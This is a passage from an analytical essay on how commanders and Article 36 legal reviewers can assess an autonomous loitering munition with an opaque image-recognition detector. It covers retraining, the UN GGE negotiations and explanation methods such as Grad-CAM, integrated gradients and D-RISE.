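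Wood would rather give each system a dedicated handler who, like a dog handler, trains with it and learns when it is likely to go wrong. He cites as a warning the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which in 1988 shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, none of which an explanation of the software would have fixed. One case can show that explanations are not sufficient, but it cannot show that they are generally of little use to operators. The handler proposal also suits loitering munitions rather badly, because a handler cannot keep working with a munition that is destroyed in its first successful attack. A soldier could learn how the detector behaves over hundreds of simulated flights, but a software update might change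 that overnight.

### The same munition with and without a veto

Suppose the munition begins to dive at a combine harvester half hidden by dust at the edge of a field, and an operator has six seconds to stop it. A saliency map that highlights the churned ground instead of the vehicle would give the operator a reason to call off the attack. A map that highlights the vehicle would be a much weaker reason to let it continue, because the detector may have mistaken the harvester's unloading pipe for a gun barrel. Wood worries that a tired operator will treat both maps as approval, and only experiments can show how often that happens. In this case the operator has enough reason to stop without a map, because the picture is too unclear to verify the target.

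If jamming has cut the link, Wood is right that no explanation of the detection can help anyone during this attack. But if engineers had discovered during development that the detector relied on mud, they could have told commanders not to launch near farmland after rain. The commander would have needed only that restriction, although the engineers might have needed many explanations of single outputs to arrive at it. Kwik and Van Engers want this division of labour, and Wood has no reason to object.

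Wood disagrees with Kwik and Van Engers about a munition that performs well although nobody has been able to find out what its detector relies on. Wood would accept it if tests and experience had made it predictable enough. Kwik and Van Engers think that a state which sacrifices all interpretability for performance is not complying with the law. Wood's position seems better if we consider only foresight and precaution. A commander who has a low error rate from trials in similar terrain, and who keeps to that terrain, has anticipated the harm about as well as the law can demand. Kwik and Van Engers have a stronger case on the duty to find and correct the cause of a wrongful strike, because a good error rate does not fulfil that duty.

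### Remaining answerable

Military authors writing since 2025 mostly assume that the commander stays answerable for the attack, but they differ on how much the commander has to understand. In The Forge, Carroll points out that commanders must justify their decisions to superiors, political leaders and the public. Commanders who cannot explain a system's conclusion may therefore fall short of the standards in the Australian forces' ethics doctrine. Lindelauf and Meerveld leave open what level and type of explanation a commander needs, and think that answering this takes both military and technical expertise.

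A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, assumes that the commander will not fully understand the system. In its scenario, an ally's model recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer, none of which is about why the model chose the target. They cover whether the evidence held independently of the AI shows a lawful target, proportionality, the origin of the data and any recent change to the model, the national rules of engagement, and what the legal officer would ask with ten more seconds.

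The Cove also suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and any warning about its data, and that the commander acknowledge each aloud. This would leave a clear record, but it wouldn't help a commander who doesn't know how often recommendations scored 0.94 are right. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute in Hawaii, warns that confidence scores and procedural checks can serve as "moral insulation", so that leaders feel that violence is technically authorised and not their own. An army can evidently meet Wood's requirement on paper with a score or a spoken procedure as easily as with an explanation.

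Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, proposes that commanders get to know AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks, through their record on mission tasks. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, notes that these records are uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes ten seconds. A commander therefore can't infer from success in hard cases that a system will handle easy ones. Nichols holds the commander who fields the agents responsible, because an agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind in law. He also warns that copies with the same weights can fail together, and the same would be true of two hundred munitions with the same detector. He would keep his pilot units away from physical force for now, so his proposal doesn't support launching the munition. American policy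 on this may change soon, because according to Nichols a June 2026 national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command".

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how a commander answered for a mistaken attack that involved no AI. Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. He authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he opposes leaving lethal decisions in close ground combat to machines. Although he was wrong, he could call the decision his own because he had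 weighed the reports and chosen. The commander of an unsupervised munition has to weigh the evidence before launch, without having seen the object the munition will hit.

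## What a legal reviewer has to establish before a weapon is fielded

A government must decide whether its forces may have the example munition before any commander can launch it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This legal review usually falls to a government or military lawyer, who depends on engineers and testers for the facts. The article does not prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result.

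A legal reviewer has to consider what the munition might hit in every kind of place where the forces are likely to use it, often years before anyone knows where the war will be. A commander has to foresee this only for one area at one time.

### Normal and expected use

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper whose text dates from late 2025, requires a reviewer to be satisfied that an autonomous weapon is lawful in its "normal or expected circumstances and manner of use". The reviewer doesn't have to rule out every misuse, since a soldier can commit murder with a lawful rifle. But the description of normal use has to be honest. If an army says it wants a munition for open steppe but its war plans also cover towns, the review has to cover towns too.

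The reviewer should therefore ask for the plans themselves: the intended targets, terrain and seasons, the length of the flight, who watches the video, what happens when the radio link fails, and who may change the threshold of 0.80. The reviewer should then request a description of the training data that states where the pictures came from, what weather and terrain they show, how many show each type of vehicle, and which civilian vehicles appear in them. If the plans include farmland in autumn and the pictures include no combine harvesters, the reviewer has found a serious gap without knowing anything about the network's weights.

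A manufacturer can describe its data even if the network is opaque, but it may choose to keep that information secret, and a ministry has little leverage once it has paid. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in a note on the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the system. Procurement is also the time to include a right to the data description and test records in the contract.

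### Weapons that treaties already prohibit

The reviewer then checks the munition against bans and restrictions on particular kinds of weapon. The ICRC's list includes biological and chemical weapons, weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, blinding lasers, and incendiary weapons. For this check, the reviewer needs the warhead's specification and measurements of its blast, fragments and heat. An anti-tank warhead may well set a vehicle on fire, but the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers only those "primarily designed" to burn.

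The detector has no bearing on whether the munition is a prohibited weapon. A munition filled with nerve agent would be unlawful even if its makers could explain every detection, and using a neural network to choose the target does not make an ordinary explosive charge prohibited. The reviewer would have more to check if the munition could land and wait for a vehicle to approach, because it would then work much like a mine and might come under the CCW's rules on mines.

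### Can the munition be directed, and its effects limited?

Customary law also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. For the example munition, the reviewer can answer most of the question about effects without understanding the detector. The reach of the blast is measurable, and ordinary code that engineers wrote and can read enforces the edge of the search area and the time limit. The reviewer should ask for evidence from trials that the munition disarmed or destroyed itself when it reached that edge, ran out of time or lost its link. The ICRC wants such a mechanism in any autonomous weapon that its users cannot monitor and deactivate.

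A commander's ability to direct the munition depends on its target profile, the general description of the objects that will trigger a strike. The ICRC expects the reviewer to consider whether this profile fits the legal definition of a military objective. For an anti-radiation missile, the reviewer could read a list of radar frequencies. The munition's profile instead consists of the detector's learned function and the 0.80 threshold, so it is not written down. Opacity does hinder the review here, because the reviewer can find out what the profile includes only by having engineers show the detector many objects and record which ones score above the threshold.

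The report on these tests should give separate results for tanks, burnt-out hulls, armoured ambulances with and without a red cross, harvesters, tractors and lorries, in sun, dust and snow, because a single accuracy figure would be nearly useless. It should include enough trials of each to reveal uncommon errors. The reviewer should also ask for a failure analysis, in which the engineers describe each false alarm, what they think caused it, and whether it recurred after they made a change.

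Saliency maps and other explanations belong in the file too, mainly as a guide to further tests. If the maps for several false alarms highlight mud, the reviewer can ask the engineers to replace the mud in those pictures with tarmac. If a tractor's score then falls from 0.85 to 0.30, the drop is evidence that the mud raised the score, whether or not the maps accurately reflected what the network computed.

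The ICRC would regard an attack as indiscriminate if the user activated an autonomous weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes, or without knowing which other objects could trigger it. Nobody can test a detector on every object in the world, so the second condition, taken literally, would exclude all learned detectors. A workable version would cover the objects common where the weapon is expected to be used, and the reviewer would need a list of them with test results for each.

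Opacity causes the most difficulty in untested conditions. Suppose the detector has performed well in desert and grassland, but the army also expects to fight in orchards. If engineers knew that the detector relied on turrets and road wheels, they could argue that it would probably work wherever those are visible. Without that knowledge, the reviewer has little reason to assume the results hold in orchards, and should leave orchards out of the approval until someone has run trials there.

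### From approval with limits to refusal

The words "in some or all circumstances" allow the reviewer to find a weapon lawful in some settings and unlawful in others. Unconditional approval would make sense only if the evidence covered all the expected uses, which is unlikely for the munition, so approval with limits is more realistic. The reviewer might allow it over open country in daylight, for flights of up to ten minutes, with the threshold no lower than 0.80 and no farm machinery in the search area. A unit has to be able to check such limits, and a sergeant who has never seen the training data could not tell which scenes differ from it.

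If important evidence is missing but obtainable, the reviewer should send the munition back for testing. The suspicion about mud would justify this. The reviewer should refuse the munition if the detector often marks ordinary civilian vehicles as targets in all the expected settings and nobody can find a pattern in the errors. If farm machinery causes the false alarms, forces can avoid farmland, but they have no such option when errors may happen anywhere.

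Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also see reviews as a way to prevent the use of inherently unlawful weapons and to limit the use of others where they cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with humanitarian law.

### Does existing law already forbid opaque weapons?

On the ICRC's account, the reviewer should apparently refuse the munition if nobody has been able to find out what the detector relies on, even if the weapon has done well in trials across all its expected settings. The ICRC starts from the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. It argues that if a system is so opaque that people cannot "understand, predict or explain" its output, at the review, during use or both, its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. Using it would be "tantamount to blind firing",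 so existing law prohibits it. The ICRC adds that a reviewer can assess an autonomous weapon only if it is understandable, predictable and explainable.

This argument is convincing for a weapon whose effects nobody can predict. It is much less convincing for one whose effects are predictable even though its outputs are unexplained, because a commander with good trial results for the terrain is not firing blind. The comparison shows that people need to foresee a weapon's effects, but not that they also need to explain its outputs.

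In practice, the ICRC also expects users to know less than the word "explain" suggests. They should understand the sensors, the target profile, the possible errors, and how weather, darkness or enemy deception might affect the weapon. The ICRC compares this with knowing whether GPS or a laser guides a bomb, because jamming can disrupt GPS guidance and smoke can disrupt laser guidance. Engineers could supply nearly all of this information for the example munition, but they could describe the target profile only through test results.

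The ICRC is stricter about complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities. It finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects, and concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. A better reason to worry is that the probabilities measured in trials may not hold in battle, when the enemy is trying to confuse the swarm. Probability alone can't be the problem, since artillery crews also know only how widely their shells tend to scatter.

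Several governments, including the United States, reject the claim that the law already requires explanation. The United Kingdom supported explainability as a technical measure but said, according to the United Nations transcript, that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Under Sanders and Copeland's standard of predictable and reliable compliance, a reviewer could also approve an unexplained detector within suitable limits. They discussed the value of reviews again, with Liivoja, in *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (2022).

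The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing rules, and gives this as a reason for a new treaty. A ban on unexplained weapons is therefore hard to treat as settled law. The most defensible reading is that a reviewer must refuse a weapon if nobody can foresee its effects in expected use. Opacity may be why nobody can foresee them, but good trials can sometimes make up for it. The ICRC also expects the reviewer to consider what the law requires after an attack, and its case there, like that of Kwik and Van Engers, is stronger.

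### A retrained detector

A review applies to the weapon as it was on the day of the review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario from a symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that the sensors no longer recognise them. The other side updates its software, and may have to update it again within hours as the enemy changes its disguises.

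Suppose this happens to the example munition, and the detector now finds only 40 out of 100 disguised tanks. The engineers add 2,000 pictures of tanks covered in tyres to the training data and retrain the network, which then finds 93. But retraining can change all twenty million weights, so nobody can point to one changed line of code and list what it affects. The old test reports describe a detector that the munition no longer carries. The new one may have learned that tyres are a sign of tanks, and it could then mistake silage heaps for tanks, since many farmers weigh down the covers with old tyres.

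The reviewer should ask the engineers to run both versions on the same archive of pictures, because a new version that makes fewer mistakes overall can still make mistakes that the old one did not. Suppose the archive contains 20,000 pictures without an armoured vehicle, and the old version produces a false alarm in 100 of them and the new version in 90. If only 60 pictures cause a false alarm in both versions, 30 of the new version's mistakes are new. All 30 might be tractors parked beside silage heaps, and an instruction to avoid farmland at harvest time would not protect a farmer fetching silage in February.

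This comparison doesn't require an explanation of either version. But it can reveal only mistakes that the detector makes on pictures in the archive, so someone has to think of adding pictures of tyres on farms. They might think of it after seeing a saliency map that highlights the tyres on a tank.

Governments and the ICRC disagree about when such a change requires a new legal review. The ICRC would require one whenever a modification alters how the weapon functions or what effects it has, including changes from machine learning that influence how it selects or engages targets. Almost any retraining of the detector would then require a review. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS set a higher threshold, a "significant impact" on those functions or on the anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Arab Emirates wanted to keep the threshold high so that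 minor changes would not automatically lead to reviews. The UK preferred "material", which it considered more familiar to legal reviewers. The chair told delegations on 3 September, according to the transcript, that he now used that word throughout the text.

The United States proposed to review modifications that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances, or "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". One advantage of this wording is that it connects the new review to the operating limits in the old one. The silage problem would clearly qualify for review, since the forces would now have to avoid farms in winter as well.

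Under any of these standards, nobody can tell whether a retrained detector has changed significantly, materially or substantially until someone has tested it. Every new version therefore needs comparison tests, even if only some need a full review. The original approval could specify which results would let an update go ahead, for example no new type of civilian object among the false alarms and no higher error rate in any approved setting. If the archive and the tests were ready before the war, a legal officer might be able to check the results within hours. The same procedure should cover changes to the threshold, because lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 alters none of the weights but may cause the munition to strike vehicles it would not have struck before.

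This approach would not work for a detector that kept learning during the flight, because nobody would have tested the version that chose the target. The December draft recommends that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. The example detector's weights stay fixed from launch to impact, so the reviewer at least knows which version will choose the target.

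According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the UK also pointed out a flaw in the wording of the September draft, which would have states review whether a modification complies with humanitarian law. New weights can't comply with or violate the law by themselves, so the reviewer has to ask whether forces can still use the modified weapon lawfully.

### Who carries out reviews

Few states have disclosed that they review new weapons. Researchers in the 2010s generally counted fewer than twenty, although more than 170 states are party to the Protocol. Some governments may hold reviews without announcing them. Sanders and Copeland described state practice as limited and noted that it had no standard methods. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert meeting in Sydney in April 2024 with participants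 from eight states, including Australia, New Zealand and Norway. Membership of the Protocol doesn't reliably show which states hold reviews. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the Geneva group that some parties have no review procedure, while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones.

Cost is part of the explanation. In the SIPRI paper *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin points out that assessing these weapons requires significant technical and financial resources, and recommends that states share information to reduce the cost of testing. The December draft encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A small state that buys the munition could save a good deal of work by using the seller's test reports, but it would still have to test the detector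 on its own farm machinery.

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, argued that national reviews are not enough to address autonomous weapons. The group said its work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had pointed to the benefits of publishing some results, involving independent bodies and triggering "further review where new evidence of harm comes to light". Such further review is particularly useful for a learned detector. If a munition hits a tractor beside a silage heap, the reviewer should reconsider the approval even though nobody has changed the software.

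States also disagree about who must review new weapons. Sanders and Copeland argue in a post for the ILA Reporter that every state must, whether or not a treaty expressly says so. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, does not accept this. The December draft said that states "should" conduct reviews, and by September the chair's text said "must", in accordance with each state's obligations. The United States objected to "must" and refused to accept the separate clause on modifications as drafted. Russia called that clause redundant because a legal review already covers modifications. Pakistan thought reviewing modifications was more important for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind.

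A few hours before the group adopted its report, the paragraph on reviews still contained the word "must". According to the United Nations transcript of that session, Turkey said that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that joining the consensus did not mean recognising the provisions as customary law. No treaty on autonomous weapons has followed, so Article 36 remains the binding rule for parties to the Protocol. It leaves each state to decide how well its reviewers must understand a detector before they approve it.

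## How explanations are produced for image-recognition networks

To learn whether the turret or the mud raised the example munition's score to 0.88, a reviewer has to ask engineers, who can choose among several methods. Most of these methods produce post hoc explanations, which engineers calculate after the network has produced its output. The most common form is the saliency map, and the methods that produce these maps are called attribution methods.

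Researchers designed most attribution methods for classifiers, networks that give a whole image a single label. A detector also draws boxes around objects, often several in one image, so engineers have to specify which box they are explaining. In *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) describe research on explaining detectors as relatively scarce, but it is growing. One of their searches found 3,680 articles from 2024, compared with 1,070 from 2022.

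### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Given an image, the network's weights and a score to explain, engineers can calculate how the score would change with each pixel value. They use the same calculus as in training but keep the weights fixed. This produces one number per pixel value, called its gradient, which they can display as brightness. A reviewer could then see which pixels would affect the score most if they became slightly lighter or darker.

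Gradients describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose a feature inside the detector responds to turrets and reaches its maximum once half a turret is visible. If the whole turret is in view, slightly changing its pixels has no effect, so the gradient there is zero, even if the score would fall sharply without the turret. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan demonstrated this problem with a one-variable network in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and argued that it causes maps to highlight irrelevant features. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues pointed out in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that fine-grained pixel maps can also look nearly identical whichever label the engineers choose.

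Grad-CAM, the method they proposed, uses feature maps from a late layer of the network. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one feature appears at each place in the image. Engineers calculate the gradient of the label's number z with respect to every value in a feature map, then average these gradients to get a single weight for that map:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and N is the number of cells in the grid. The saliency map is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

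L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. If the example detector's last feature maps have 20 by 20 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the frame, and a vehicle 60 pixels long fills about two cells. The reviewer could use Grad-CAM to tell whether the evidence came from the vehicle or from the far side of the field, but hardly whether it came from the turret or the mud under the tracks.

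Grad-CAM is fast because it takes one run of the network and part of a backward calculation. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) describes a headset that uses a relative of Grad-CAM to overlay live heat maps from YOLO detectors on the wearer's surroundings. An operator with six seconds to stop a weapon's dive could therefore have a heat map in time.

A saliency map might highlight objects other than the one being explained. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that Grad-CAM, applied to a YOLO detector, highlighted all the objects of similar categories instead of only the selected one. Newer gradient methods such as ODAM produce a separate map for each detection.

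### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with the flat stretches by calculating gradients at many points instead of one. Engineers choose a baseline, an input that contains no evidence, which for images is usually a black frame. They brighten it in steps until it becomes the real picture, calculate the gradients at each step and add them up. For pixel value i, the integrated gradient is:

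IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the score, x the picture, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The pixels' contributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. If the baseline, a black frame, scores 0.02 and the picture scores 0.88, the contributions total 0.86. A reviewer could use them to see how the score divides among the turret, the hull and the ground.

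The choice of baseline affects the attributions. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a gun barrel in deep shadow gets no credit however much the detector depends on its outline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They give four sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods. Such proofs show that the method divides up a score consistently, but a reviewer may not need to know how the score is divided among pixels.

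### Three answers about one score

A made-up score with two features shows how much an explanation depends on the choice of method. Let F = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ measures the evidence of a gun barrel and x₂ the evidence of a hull. (Unlike the detector's score, F can exceed 1.) The input is (2, 3), so F is 6, and the baseline is (0, 0), where F is 0.

The gradient for the barrel is x₂, which is 3, and the gradient for the hull is x₁, which is 2. For integrated gradients, the features at point α on the path are 2α and 3α, so the barrel gets 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3 and the hull gets 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3. If an engineer instead sets either feature to zero and leaves the other unchanged, the score falls from 6 to 0, so each feature gets 6.

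| Calculation | Barrel | Hull | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 3 | 2 | How much would the score rise per unit of extra evidence? |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | How does the score of 6 divide between the features? |
| Setting one feature to zero | 6 | 6 | How far would the score fall without this feature? |

All three calculations are correct. The last two numbers add up to 12, twice the score, because the score requires both features and the calculation gives each one full credit. The reviewer needs this last calculation if the enemy may hide the barrel under a tarpaulin. An engineer who says that the barrel "mattered most" has evidently used gradients, and should name that method in the explanation.

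Changing the baseline also changes the result. Starting from (1, 1), where F is 1, integrated gradients assign 2 to the barrel and 3 to the hull, so the hull now seems more important even though the input and the score are the same.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to divide a score among features. Engineers add the features one at a time in every possible order and average what each one contributes. In the example, whichever feature comes second contributes all 6, so each feature averages 3, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a score equal to the smaller of two features, with an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole score to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally, and the researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".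 Two saliency maps may therefore differ even though neither contains an error.

### Covering parts of the image

Engineers can also explain an output without access to the network's weights. In occlusion, they cover each square of the image in turn, run the detector again and record how far the score falls. With squares of 32 by 32 pixels that do not overlap, a frame from the munition takes 400 runs. A reviewer can then see whether the detector would still mark the vehicle if a tree hid its turret. But if either the turret or the hull is enough by itself for the detector to mark the vehicle, covering one at a time will suggest that neither matters.

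RISE covers many parts of an image at once with random masks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a typical set-up with 4,000 masks, each made from an 8 by 8 grid of cells. The program multiplies each mask by the score the network gives the masked image, then averages the results, so parts that were visible when the score was high appear bright. The size of the cells limits the detail, and random masks can produce images unlike anything real, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out.

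Petsiuk and colleagues adapted RISE to detectors under the name D-RISE. The engineers choose a box and its label, generate about 5,000 masks and run the detector on every masked frame. Because the detector may now place its boxes elsewhere, the program compares each new box with the chosen one:

similarity = overlap × label similarity × objectness

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Some detectors also give an objectness score for whether a box contains any object. If a mask leaves a box with an overlap of 0.75, a label similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.80, the similarity is the product of the three, 0.57. The program keeps the best match in each frame and adds up the masks, each weighted by the similarity of its best match.

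The example detector has no objectness score, so the engineers would have to include the label score itself in the formula. Otherwise the map would miss most of the effect of masking, because label similarity depends only on the proportions among the label scores. If a mask cuts "armoured vehicle" from 0.88 to 0.22 and "lorry" from 0.08 to 0.02, the proportions are unchanged, and so is the similarity.

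D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because the engineers can supply the box themselves. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps, which suggests that the network responded to some of the right evidence. A reviewer could use such a map to investigate the tanks disguised with tyres. The method can also expose a spurious cue. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on pictures with a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes marked empty background as a hydrant, and the map highlighted the dot.

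Producing these explanations takes too long for an operator. D-RISE needed about 70 seconds per image with a YOLO detector in 2020. A newer YOLO model processed 133 frames a second in a 2026 test, but at that speed 5,000 masked frames would still take 38 seconds unless the engineers spread the work over several processors. A Swedish defence research agency report, whose abstract appears in We Count's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found explanation techniques useful mainly to developers looking for bugs.

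### Radar and infrared

Some munitions might use radar instead of an ordinary camera. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes received at different angles. The images are noisy and distorted, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that only experienced viewers can detect the subtle differences between them. A heat map on such an image is little help to an officer who cannot recognise the part it highlights.

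Engineers can make the result easier to read by dividing the image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background (clutter), and calculating one Shapley value for each. This requires running the network on only eight combinations of the parts. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) did this for several networks on MSTAR, a set of radar images of vehicles that US military research agencies released in the 1990s. Clutter accounted for more than 20 per cent of the score in every ordinarily trained network, and for more than the vehicle did in two of them. After training designed to reduce reliance on clutter, its share was below 10 per cent in all of them.

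Removing the background and measuring the change in accuracy answers the reviewer's question about mud much more directly than a heat map does. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which removing the background clutter cut a network's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, and it reproduces the effect of the background with a modern network. The drop probably overstates how much the network relied on clutter, because a vehicle on an empty background looks unlike anything in the training data.

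*Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) tested models that accept images and answer questions in text. A large share of their correct answers about infrared images came with written reasons unrelated to heat, such as shape or the reflection of headlights. An operator can read a sentence about a warm engine faster than a heat map, but should check it against the temperatures in the image.

### Similar pictures, altered pictures and concepts

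A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not how the network used them. Engineers can supplement the map with the most similar training pictures, which they find by comparing the internal values the network computes for the new image with those stored for every training picture. If the munition marks an object in an orchard and the closest matches are all tanks in open desert, the reviewer learns that the training data contained little like it. But *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) warns that distances between internal values can be misleading. A close match also doesn't prove that the training picture influenced the network's weights.

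A counterfactual image is an edited version of the original that changes the network's output. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as finding the smallest change that would flip the prediction. For the munition, that means lowering the score from 0.88 to below 0.80, or z from 2.0 to below about 1.39. A generative model, a network that produces realistic images, alters the picture step by step until the score crosses the threshold. If drying out the mud in the picture is enough, the reviewer has a good reason to order trials on wet ground. The paper's method lets users switch named concepts on and off and leaves the rest of the picture largely unchanged.

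Good counterfactuals are hard to produce. According to *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), the edit should be as small as possible, noticeable, realistic, and confined to the regions the network relied on. Most earlier methods needed a generative model fitted to the kind of image being explained, which would be difficult with scarce military pictures. *MaskDiME* (2026) avoids extra training and is designed to reduce the long running times and heavy memory use of its predecessors. Several different small edits may also work for the same image. Drying the mud and shortening the barrel might each take the score below 0.80, so a reviewer who sees only one of the two pictures would get a partial answer.

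Concept-based explanations describe the detector's general behaviour. To test the effect of mud, for example, engineers collect pictures with and without it and find the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two sets. They then calculate how the score for "armoured vehicle" changes along that direction. This shows the reviewer whether mud tends to raise the score across many images, but only if someone has thought to test for it. According to research cited in *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), the result also depends considerably on which pictures are chosen.

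### Networks designed to be interpretable

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A post hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. Rudin also shows that, for one photograph of a husky, the saliency maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

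The argument about matching is strongest against explanations that offer a simplified copy of the model, and weaker against measurements. If covering the turret lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.31, that drop is a fact about this detector and this image, although it leaves much unexplained.

Many people believe that interpretable models are less accurate. Selvaraju and colleagues described this trade-off as typical, and *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a policy brief on military AI, treats it as a central problem. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. Her main evidence comes from tabular data whose columns already have meanings. In one case, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. She also argues that when the data permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is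 probably interpretable.

Individual pixels don't have meanings, and Rudin makes the weaker claim for images that developers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. Her example is a prototype network that identifies birds. During training, the network selects parts of training pictures as prototypes, such as the typical head of a sparrow. It then compares parts of a new image with the prototypes and uses the weighted sum of the similarities to determine the species. If the munition's detector worked this way, an operator could see that it had matched a barrel in the new image with one in a training picture, and this explanation would be part of the computation that produced the output.

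Recent results give Rudin some support. In *PIEDet*, Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a prototype-based version of a YOLO detector and tested it on everyday objects in poor light. It scored 69.1 per cent on a standard measure of detection accuracy, against 64.4 for the ordinary version, and was slightly faster. On one dataset, it produced its maps about 30 times faster than D-RISE. However, it makes only one map per label, so an operator with two vehicles in the frame would get a single map for both.

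PIEDet's prototypes are also less informative than Rudin's because they are lists of numbers, not parts of pictures. The detector multiplies each list by the features at each location, adds a constant and converts the sum to a score. The last layer of an ordinary one-stage detector does almost the same thing. PIEDet differs mainly in its training, which keeps the prototypes distinct and rewards strong matches inside the labelled boxes. A map centred on the vehicle doesn't rule out mud as a cause, since the features at that location also depend on the surroundings.

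Baniecki and Biecek object more generally that a prototype network's measure of similarity may not match what looks alike to people. For example, an operator may think the network has matched two gun barrels when it has matched two shadows.

In concept bottleneck models, the network first scores named concepts, such as a turret or tracks, and then computes the label from these scores alone. An engineer can set "turret" to zero and see whether the label changes. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this restriction often lowers accuracy and proposes to recover some of the loss by training the model with help from an opaque one. The concept scores can also carry hidden information. If the "turret" score is slightly higher whenever there is mud, the last stage can use the mud to choose the label without anyone noticing. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to prevent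 this leakage by replacing the concept scores with a written description and training the stages separately.

*COMIX* (2025) explains that, for any given image, the layers of a B-cos network are equivalent to a single linear operation. Engineers can read each pixel's contribution directly from that operation instead of estimating it, but they still have to interpret a pattern of pixels.

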